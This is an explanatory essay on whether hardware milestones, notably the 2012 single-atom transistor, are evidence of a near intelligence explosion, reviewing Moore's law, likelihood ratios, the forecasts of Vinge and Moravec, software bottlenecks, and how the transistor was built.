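# Do hardware milestones show that an intelligence explosion is near?

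## The hardware argument and how to test it

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that AI systems cause by doing the work of improving AI. People have forecast one since the 1960s, and some based their dates on how fast computer hardware improves. Anyone who reasons this way would treat a very small electronic part as evidence about when the explosion will come. In February 2012, for example, physicists from Australia, the United States and South Korea announced a working transistor based on a single phosphorus atom, according to Scientific American's *Transistor Shrunk Down to Scale of Single Phosphorus Atom*. Whether this transistor is a sign that an intelligence explosion is near depends on how many steps lie between the device and the explosion, and on whether physicists would have built it even if no explosion were near.

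### Hardware, software and the explosion

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and computers do arithmetic by turning such switches on and off. Each chip on a phone's circuit board contains a piece of silicon with transistors etched into it, as the engineer Suman Datta explains in Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?* (2026). Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI systems, and researchers measure it in arithmetic operations. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys.

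Software progress means getting more capability from the same compute, through better algorithms (the procedures a program follows), better data and better training methods. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software progress. A company that doubles its compute while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute it had before. Better transistors can contribute to the doubling of compute, but the threefold efficiency gain has to come from software progress.

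In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

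This argument is about skill at design and does not involve small components. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) states in its abstract that designing such a machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

"Technological singularity" is a looser term, which the novelist Vernor Vinge introduced in the 1980s. Chalmers found three uses of it. Some people mean ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, some mean a moment when speed and intelligence become infinite, and some just mean Good's explosion. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where nothing is infinite but an outside observer has great difficulty seeing any further. In this sense, the singularity is the point beyond which nobody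 can foresee the changes that greater-than-human intelligence will drive. Measuring the distance to such a point seems hard. An intelligence explosion is easier to look for, because researchers can measure how fast AI is improving and how much of the work AI systems do.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, originally described a faster doubling and defined it more specifically.

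Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components to a simple chip lowers the cost of each, since they share one piece of silicon and one package. Past a certain number, so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected this number to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975, which is roughly a doubling every year. He based the forecast on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore returned to the subject in 1975, and a doubling every two years became the usual form of the prediction.

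So the trend was about cheap manufacture from the start. Moore mentioned that researchers were studying "more exotic techniques", such as electron beams, to make even smaller structures, but he set them aside because ordinary optical methods were good enough. A record for the smallest laboratory transistor is therefore not a data point on Moore's curve, though it becomes relevant if someone can make that transistor cheaply by the billion.

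### The argument in steps

The hardware argument runs from cheap computing power to an explosion. The computer scientist Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, attributed versions of it to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and James Martin, and set it out roughly as follows:

1. Moore's law will lead to cheap processors as powerful as the human brain, by 2040 for example.
2. Once such processors are cheap, human-level AI will follow within three decades.
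3. AI of that level will set off an intelligence explosion.

The argument's conclusion is an intelligence explosion by 2070, though the dates vary with the version. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, allowed two decades for the software and arrived at human-level AI before 2060. They presented the argument to examine it, and they worried that software might be the limit.

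Part of the argument's appeal is that, under exponential growth, even a large error about the brain changes the predicted date relatively little. Kurzweil put the computation needed to reproduce the brain's functions at between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. That hundredfold range is about 6.6 doublings, so if price-performance doubles every two years, it moves the date by about 13 years. No comparable calculation exists for the second premise, because there is no trend line for when a missing idea will be found. Kurzweil said explicitly that his estimate covered only hardware, and he expected the software methods to come from reverse-engineering the brain within a couple of decades.

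Starting from an atomic-scale device makes the argument longer, because the device has to become a product before it can make anything cheap. Five things have to go right:

1. **The device works.** It may do so only in a laboratory. The experimenters had cooled the 2012 transistor to about two hundredths of a degree above absolute zero when they took their measurements, according to Route Fifty's *Single-atom transistor* (2012).
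2. **Manufacturers can mass-produce it.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in an announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, described transistors of this size as notoriously difficult to fabricate. Its own team was only the second in the world to build a single-atom one. A different single-atom switch, from Germany, consists of metal rather than semiconductors. Fortune's *German researchers have built a quantum transistor using just a single atom* (2018) judged it to be probably years away from real computers even if someone could produce it economically.
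3. **Mass production makes compute cheap.** A smaller switch can cost more than a larger one. It is also only one part of a computer. Modern AI models often lose more to the time and energy spent moving data to and from memory chips than to a shortage of raw compute, according to TechCentral's *Top SA computer scientist on IBM's chip breakthrough* (2026).
4. **Cheap compute yields capable AI.** Here the missing piece may be an algorithm. A payroll program on a computer a thousand times faster is still a payroll program, and it finishes sooner. For compute to become intelligence, somebody has to write software that gets better when it has more compute to work with.
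5. **Capable AI improves AI, and quickly enough to accelerate progress.** Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the work may have to wait for experiments and for tasks that AI cannot do.

Chalmers thought in 2010 that extrapolating hardware was "not a good guide" to progress in AI, because the field's history suggested that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to the right algorithms. His view is now partly out of date. Researchers have since found learning methods whose results improve as compute grows, so the inference from more compute to capable AI is far stronger than it was. But those methods are advances in software, and nobody could have predicted them from transistor counts.

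The last step is also less speculative than it used to be. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concluded that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level that would start an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it. They define an explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because an improved AI system can return to research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years because it depends on factories and construction.

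If the single-atom transistor takes fifteen years to get from the laboratory to data centres, it cannot help cause an explosion that happens in five. But an explosion does not require this transistor, because the AI systems that now do research run on ordinary chips. A break in the chain therefore removes one reason to think that an explosion is near, but does not show that it is far away.

### How much an observation should change a belief

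A device could be a sign that an intelligence explosion is coming even if it contributes nothing to one, so tracing causes is not enough. A more general test is to compare how likely an observation would be if an explosion were near, say within ten years, with how likely it would be if one were not. The observation is evidence that an explosion is near only to the extent that it is more likely in the first case.

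The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the observation if the explosion is near, divided by the probability of the same observation if it is not. The rule for using it is simplest with odds:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an intelligence explosion within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. Then a company announces a smaller transistor. If such an announcement has a 60% chance of appearing when an explosion is near and a 50% chance when it is not, the announcement multiplies the odds by 60/50, or 1.2. The new odds are 1.2 to 9, which is a probability of 1.2/10.2, or about 12%, up about two percentage points.

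Now suppose the observation had a 50% chance in the first world and a 10% chance in the second. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the probability rises to 5/14, or about 36%. A ratio of 9 would raise it to 50%. If the ratio were 1, even an impressive feat of engineering would leave the probability unchanged.

People often forget to ask how likely a hardware milestone would be if no intelligence explosion were coming. Physicists and chip companies would still have good reasons to build smaller transistors. They wanted cheaper components in 1965, and buyers of phones and servers give them the same reason today. This moves the likelihood ratio for most hardware milestones towards 1. A transistor that AI systems designed without human help would be different evidence, even if the transistor itself were identical, because it would show that AI can do the design work alone.

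Another mistake is to count each announcement as separate evidence. Ten announcements, each with a ratio of 1.2, would together give a ratio of about 6.2 and raise the 10% to about 41%. This calculation is correct only if the announcements are independent of each other given which of the two worlds is real. Announcements from a single industry that is keeping to its plans are far from independent, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

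A halt in hardware progress can be stronger evidence than continued progress. Suppose, again with invented figures, that chips keep improving with a probability of 95% if an intelligence explosion is near and 85% if it is not. Seeing them improve raises a 10% probability that the explosion is near to only about 11%. Seeing them stop lowers it to about 4%, because a halt is a third as likely if the explosion is near (5% against 15%). Someone can therefore consistently regard hardware as important to AI and still learn very little from news that it has improved again.

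### Why an exponential curve has no knee

Another way to predict the date of an intelligence explosion from hardware is to look at the growth chart. Kurzweil wrote in *Reinventing humanity* that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive". If the curve has a knee and we are just past it, the explosion must be close.

An exponential curve has no such point. A quantity grows exponentially if its increase is always proportional to its current size, which means that it always takes the same time to double. If the doubling time is two years, the curve stands at 1/32 of its final height (about 3%) ten years before the right-hand edge of the chart, and at about a thousandth twenty years before. The line therefore seems to lie flat until the last decade and then shoot up, wherever the chart ends, whether in 1985 or 2025. The blogger amitp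 (2005), in *Singularity is near*, pointed out that the apparent knee will always be near the right edge, so it always seems to have happened recently. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the curve is a straight line with no bend.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on the blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly argued that anyone who infers from an exponential curve that the singularity is near would have inferred the same at every earlier date. Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but replied that the level still matters. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Only a few thousand scientists cared when it grew from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world.

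This is a fair reply, but it drops the argument from the knee of the curve. The argument now depends on a threshold, and the curve doesn't show where it is. Finding it requires knowing how much compute a given ability needs, which depends on the algorithms. The curve also doesn't have to continue. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that natural exponential growth always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off.

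A different kind of growth would become infinite at a specific date. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, notes that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to keep shrinking towards zero. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of work by the designers. Once the designers are AI systems running on those computers, each doubling also doubles the designers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would stop the process before then.

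Felten doubted that much in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a comment on the post, that the human population had done so for most of history, as its annual growth rate rose from 0.001% to 1%. The assumption about design work is more doubtful. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, past doublings in hardware took a growing amount of design effort, so a fixed number of designers would have needed longer and longer for each one. We can test whether faster AI designers could more than offset that increase by checking whether the doubling time gets shorter as AI takes over the work. A steep chart with a constant doubling time is about equally likely whether or not an intelligence explosion is near, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

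## Two forecasts from the hardware curve: Vinge and Moravec

Forecasting a date from a growth chart requires a threshold. In the 1990s, Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, and the roboticist Hans Moravec both published forecasts with dates. Enough time has passed to check much of what they expected.

### Vinge's forecast

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Computers or large networks might become that intelligent, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, which had improved along a very steady curve for decades, and Vinge based the forecast "largely on this trend". Because a critic had pointed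 out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

That window is 25 years wide and has about four years left, so nobody can tell yet whether the date is right. But Vinge also described what the world would look like if the forecast was wrong, and we can check that description.

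The description starts from a disagreement at a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in 1992. A minority of the participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the hardware short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never come. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would "wake up", and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required.

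This is a better test than a date because it ties the levelling-off to a cause that matters for AI. If hardware stalled because computers could not take over enough of the design work, they would be failing at one of the tasks in Good's account of an intelligence explosion.

Twelve years later, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing professionals not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He offered scenarios instead, including three based on what can happen to exponential growth. In the first, growth collapses because a catastrophe disables the semiconductors on which nearly everything depends. In the second, growth levels off, and programmers spend their careers digging through old software. In the third, growth continues at least long enough to produce the singularity.

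Signs of saturation would include bloated software that delivers less and less, and the failure of enormous software projects. Another sign would be software following what Vinge called Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's law, under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Exponential hardware growth would then produce only linear improvement in software. In a second talk that September, Vinge (2005) added weak demand for new hardware as a sign, but still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic scenario.

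### One curve levels off

By the time of these talks, one of the hardware curves, processor clock speed, had already flattened. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. It had climbed for decades, and Intel's chips reached 2 gigahertz (two billion steps per second) in August 2001. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) says that on the earlier trend, 10-gigahertz chips should have appeared by early 2005. Intel had reached only 3.4 gigahertz, and in late 2004 it abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip.

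Heat was the main obstacle. A chip's power consumption is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its supply voltage. As long as engineers could lower the voltage with each generation of smaller transistors, they could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Halving the voltage, for example, would allow four times the clock speed at the same power. By 2004 they could no longer lower the voltage enough, so a faster clock meant a hotter chip. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimated that the performance of a single processor had grown about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, and forecast that it would only about double per decade afterwards.

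Transistor counts still kept rising. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip, as Rupp describes in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*. An Intel processor from 2014 had a clock only slightly faster than a 2004 Pentium 4 but far more computing capacity, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling*. Graphics chips took this much further. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 21,760 small cores for a gaming card. They run at up to 2.41 gigahertz, slower than a good desktop processor of 2004.

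Extra cores help only if a program can divide its work among them. Sutter warned that two 3-gigahertz cores do not amount to one 6-gigahertz processor, and that most programs of the time could use only one core. The National Research Council found in 2011 that nobody had a compelling general method for programming parallel machines. Neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI, suit parallel machines very well because they consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers, and most of these multiplications can run at the same time.

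So a levelling-off came roughly when Vinge said it might, but it was caused by heat rather than by people's inability to design more complex chips, which went on getting more complex. Heat would have stopped the rise in clock speeds whether or not an explosion was near, so the likelihood ratio of the stall is close to 1. Someone who watched only clock speeds in 2005 could easily have concluded that Vinge's singularity would not happen, even though transistor counts were still rising as before.

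### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Vinge's essay contains no calculation of how much hardware a mind needs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, provided one. It starts from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand what the retina does fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar, so Moravec could work out how many computer instructions the same job takes:

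1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in each image, and it handles about ten images per second. That is 10 million detections per second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS.

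In plain operations per second, the estimate is 10^6 × 10 × 100 × 10^5 = 10^14.

Moravec checked this estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and concluded that the result supported the estimate. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

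Moravec argued that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, and he expected hardware of the required power to reach that price in the 2020s. The exact year depends a good deal on how quickly computing power doubles. AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998, and reaching the required 100 million MIPS takes between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 if computing power doubled every year, as Moravec thought it was then doing, until 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and until 2033 if it doubled every two years.

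Moravec also surveyed the exotic devices of the time, including switches made of single molecules and quantum computers that store data in single atoms. He thought they would matter sooner or later, but that human-like robots would probably "arrive without their help". His forecast therefore did not depend on atomic-scale computers, even though he tied AI closely to hardware.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his estimate grew. In 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computers and arrived at 10^12 operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he was scaling up from the retina by number of neurons instead, which gave 10^13, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he scaled by volume, because neurons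 in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. This last increase barely changed the date, because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

### Was computing power holding AI back?

A hardware forecast can be used to predict when AI will arrive only if computing power is what limits AI. Moravec argued that it was. From 1960 to 1990 the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout, because AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Moravec thought this was why AI seemed to make no progress for thirty years. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines soon began to read text and recognize speech.

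In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) argued that if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, the field could have moved much faster by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He asked whether Moravec recommended that. If progress depends instead on the most powerful computer available to any researcher, Moravec would have to show that this computer's power had also stood still, but some AI laboratories had owned large parallel machines before 1990. Hanson added that many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech, where progress did follow hardware, because these subjects seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems that they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge.

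Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a serious supercomputer, even if everyone had pooled their funds. He said the parallel machines were also hard to use. He had spent part of 1992 fitting a robot program onto one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. He said that taking the equipment from 99% of AI groups and giving it to the remaining 1% would have gained about seven years, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's own logic, the transfer would still have been worth doing.

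Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, as does a 100-MIPS computer, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI takes 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would reach that level in year 20, while ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would reach it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, because discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

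This answers the objection but weakens the forecast. If AI needs a certain amount of trial and error as well as computing power, the hardware date is only the earliest possible date. Hanson said the model didn't specify how the rate of successful trials depends on the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He added that if a larger workforce were no less efficient per person, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough and then hire millions of people. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly got much more computing power, and claimed only that computing power set the pace under the conditions of 1998.

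### What happened at the threshold

Hardware close to Moravec's forecast arrived on time. The RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. It performs 104.88 trillion operations per second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, according to HMC-Tech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Specs*, almost exactly Moravec's 10^14. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1998 and 2025, so the card's price is also close to his $1,000, although it still needs a computer around it. The match is rough, because one arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one instruction in 1998 and programs seldom reach a chip's peak rate.

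Chips for data centres go far beyond this, but mainly for low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA rates its Rubin chip at 130 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, only slightly more than the graphics card. The rating rises to 4 × 10^15 on 16-bit numbers, or 40 times Moravec's estimate, and to 5 × 10^16 when the chip runs trained AI models on 4-bit numbers, or 500 times his estimate. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that the previous generation reached up to a fifth of that last speed. These figures matter for AI only because of a discovery about software, that neural networks still work well when their numbers are very imprecise.

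A single chip falls far short of Moravec's estimate of the brain's memory. He counted one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), which makes 100,000 gigabytes. The graphics card has 32 gigabytes and a Rubin chip has 288, so matching the brain's memory would take about 3,000 of the cards or 350 Rubin chips.

The 10^14 estimate was also only one of many. Anders Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would lower Moravec's figure to between 10^12 and 10^13, although Sandberg took his count to mean that the figure was too low. He also made an estimate from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by grouping its neurons into about 10^8 columns with 10^14 links between them. If each link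 carries about 100 signals per second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions per second. More recent work puts the best guess for reproducing the brain's behaviour at about 10^15 and the high end at about 10^22.

| Estimate | Method | Operations per second | RTX 5090 cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | Switching operations | 10^12 | 0.01 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 | 0.1 |
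| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | 1 |
| Kurzweil | Reproducing the brain's functions | 10^14 to 10^16 | 1 to 100 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10^16 | 100 |
| Recent best guess | Reproducing the brain's behaviour | 10^15 | 10 |
| Recent high end | Reproducing the brain's behaviour | 10^22 | 100 million |

The high end is ten million times the recent best guess, or about 23 doublings. At two years per doubling, this difference shifts a forecast by 46 years, compared with about 13 years for Kurzweil's range.

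When the graphics card went on sale, people bought it to play games, and some used it to run AI models that others had trained on much larger machines, but it did not produce a human-level mind. The most capable AI systems were already running in data centres, and the companies that built them had not waited for hardware as powerful as a brain to fall to $1,000. Moravec had thought that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available more cheaply. Yet he also noticed why companies would do it. A factory can train a program on a big computer, and every customer's copy is then "born" fully educated, so the training cost is spread over all the copies.

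Moravec deserves some credit for getting the decade right. AI systems became able to do useful research in the 2020s, when cheap hardware reached his figure. This match is only weak evidence that computing power matters to AI, because estimates of the brain's power differ so much that hardware is bound to cross one of them in almost any decade. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, similarly combined several of these estimates with hardware trends and made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. News that a chip has passed "the power of the human brain" should therefore change few minds about an intelligence explosion, because such news was to be expected in the 2020s from the price trend alone.

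### If software is the limit

Shulman and Sandberg accepted that cheap brain-scale hardware was likely, and aimed their criticism at the step from that hardware to AI.

Much of their 2010 talk was about whether faster hardware had made AI better. It had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had allowed larger datasets. It had also helped indirectly, because the spread of computers led more clever people to study computer science. But in many areas the link was weak, and better software often brought larger improvements than better hardware. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

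Their explanation was that AI needs discoveries made one after another. A researcher cannot design the next experiment before the last one has produced a result. Ten thousand people working for one year would probably achieve less than a thousand people working for ten, even though the total working years are the same. If that is right, progress should be slow, irregular and hard to predict from any hardware curve.

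What happens next depends on how much hardware exists when the software is ready. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* page defines an overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software for them. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that $1 million buys enough computing for one human-level AI in 2030, but nobody can write the software until 2050. If price-performance doubles every two years, the same money then buys enough for 1,024 of them. There could be a thousand new researchers within days, or a smaller number that think much faster than people. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware to run the first human-level AI at far more than human speed.

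If hardware is the limit instead, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer that anyone can afford, leaving little spare capacity for more copies. An explosion can then at first go no faster than people can add hardware. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that software optimists should expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, and that software pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. They found it hard to make a coherent case for an explosion that is both late and gradual. Vinge's forecast fits this reasoning. He thought the software would take many false starts and arrive only after hardware had substantially surpassed the brain, and that the change might come "in the blink of an eye".

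If software is the limit, better transistors do little to bring the explosion closer, but each year that chips get cheaper makes the eventual explosion larger and more sudden. Slow progress in AI would then not be reassuring, because the overhang would keep growing.

Modern AI fits neither case exactly, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. A company may need all its chips for months to train one system, as in the hardware-limited case. When training ends, the same chips are free to run copies. If the company has 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten (again, invented numbers), it can run 10,000 copies at once. So there can be many copies from the start even though nobody had hardware to spare beforehand. Better software can also get more out of existing chips, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether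 that alone could sustain an explosion.

### Exponential hardware and slower gains

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) used the weak link between hardware and intelligence to argue against an intelligence explosion. He drew on a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, people had applied exponentially more computing over time, and performance had improved only linearly, as Vinge's logarithmic rule from 2005 predicts. Thorstad also compared the best chips of 1972, which had 3,500 transistors, with those of 2022, which had 114 billion, about 33 million times as many. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, then for intelligence to grow exponentially, hardware would have to grow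 faster than exponentially.

But how slow the gains look depends on the scale. A post on the Princeton CITP blog shows chess programs improving in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, measured in Elo points. A player with a 100-point lead can expect to win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Steady gains in Elo points therefore mean exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is the true measure of intelligence.

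Even linear improvement reaches any fixed level if it continues for long enough. Chess programs improved linearly and still overtook the world champion. Thorstad's evidence is therefore a poor reason to doubt that AI will match people at a given task, but a better reason to doubt that it will then rapidly pull far ahead of them, which is what he set out to question.

Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. The research organisation METR published a good candidate in March 2025. It timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which the best AI systems failed half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years, an increase of more than a thousandfold. Ability on this measure grew far faster than the number of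 transistors on the best consumer graphics card, which rose over roughly the same period from 18.6 billion in September 2018 to 92.2 billion in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* page.

The result counts against Thorstad's claim that no such measure exists, but it is not enough to support the hardware argument. A fivefold gain in transistors cannot by itself account for a thousandfold gain in task length. Companies also used many more chips and found better training methods. And a task that takes a person twice as long need not require twice the intelligence, so this scale is open to the same objection as Elo points. The ability to do AI research matters most for an explosion, and Chan and colleagues judged in 2026 that the newest systems were probably approaching the level of that ability at which an explosion could start. If they are right, Thorstad's argument bears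 mainly on how long the acceleration could last, because each further step might need a larger increase in computing than the one before.

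## The single-atom transistor of 2012

Moravec expected human-like machines to arrive without atomic-scale devices. But when physicists built a transistor around a single atom in 2012, some commentators saw it as a step towards machines smarter than people.

The physicists, led by Michelle Simmons at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, wanted instead to build a quantum computer. An ordinary computer stores each bit as a 0 or a 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both. This should make it much faster at certain tasks, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. In 1998 the physicist Bruce Kane had proposed using phosphorus atoms in silicon as qubits. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) says this required a large, regular array of phosphorus atoms, which nobody knew how to make.

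### Placing one atom

Fuechsle, Miwa and colleagues (2012), in *Realisation of a single-atom transistor in silicon*, describe how they made the device. Their main tool was a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very fine metal tip across a surface. A small current jumps the gap between the tip and the surface, and by measuring it at each point the microscope produces a map that shows single atoms. At a different voltage, the same tip can remove atoms from the surface. The team worked in these steps:

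1. They started with a silicon crystal in a vacuum, its surface covered with a layer of hydrogen one atom thick. The hydrogen works like a stencil, because phosphorus can attach only where the hydrogen is missing.
2. With the tip, they removed the hydrogen from six neighbouring silicon atoms in the centre. They also cleared two larger areas nearby, which would become the inner ends of the electrodes.
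3. They let in phosphine, a gas whose molecules consist of one phosphorus atom and three hydrogen atoms. A molecule that lands on bare silicon sheds its hydrogen onto the bare atoms around it. As many as three molecules can land on the central patch, but there is only enough bare silicon for one of them to shed all its hydrogen.
4. They heated the crystal to 350°C for about five seconds. The phosphorus atom then took the place of a silicon atom and pushed it up onto the surface. The displaced silicon atom showed up as a bright bump in the next image, which told the team that the phosphorus was in.
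5. They repeated the procedure for the rest of the electrodes and for two gates, which control the current, 54 nanometres from the phosphorus atom on either side. In these areas, phosphorus replaced about one in four silicon atoms in the layer, enough to carry a current.
6. They grew about 180 nanometres of silicon over the whole structure, keeping it at 250°C so that the atoms would stay in place. Finally, they attached metal contacts.

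The team could not choose which of the six silicon atoms the phosphorus would replace, so they give the precision as one position in the crystal either way, or 0.38 nanometres.

Steven Schofield, Simmons and others had already put single phosphorus atoms into silicon with the same kind of microscope in 2003, as they reported in *Atomically precise placement of single dopants in Si*. The advance in 2012 was building a working transistor around the atom, with electrodes and gates in the right places.

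### What the measurements showed

In a transistor, the voltage on a gate controls the current between two electrodes. In this one, electrons cross between the electrodes through the phosphorus atom. Below a gate voltage of about 0.45 volts, the atom has lost its spare electron. Between 0.45 and 0.82 volts it holds one, and above that it holds two. Within each range, a small voltage between the electrodes drives no current, because electrons do not have enough energy to get onto the atom. Near the boundaries between ranges, they do have enough energy, and current flows. The team could therefore switch the current on and off with the gates.

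The researchers also measured the energy needed to add the second electron, which was 47 ± 3 millielectronvolts (meV). The value inferred from experiments on phosphorus atoms deep inside ordinary silicon is about 44 meV. The close match is good evidence that the current passed through one phosphorus atom and that the electrodes hardly disturbed it. In earlier single-atom devices, nearby gates or surfaces had shifted the energy considerably.

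The team took the main measurements at about a twentieth of a degree above absolute zero, slightly warmer than the figure in Route Fifty's report. The transistor works up to the temperature of liquid helium, about −269°C. Tally states in *One and done*, a Purdue University article, that liquid nitrogen at −196°C would be cold enough, but Fuechsle and colleagues report measurements only at liquid-helium temperatures and below.

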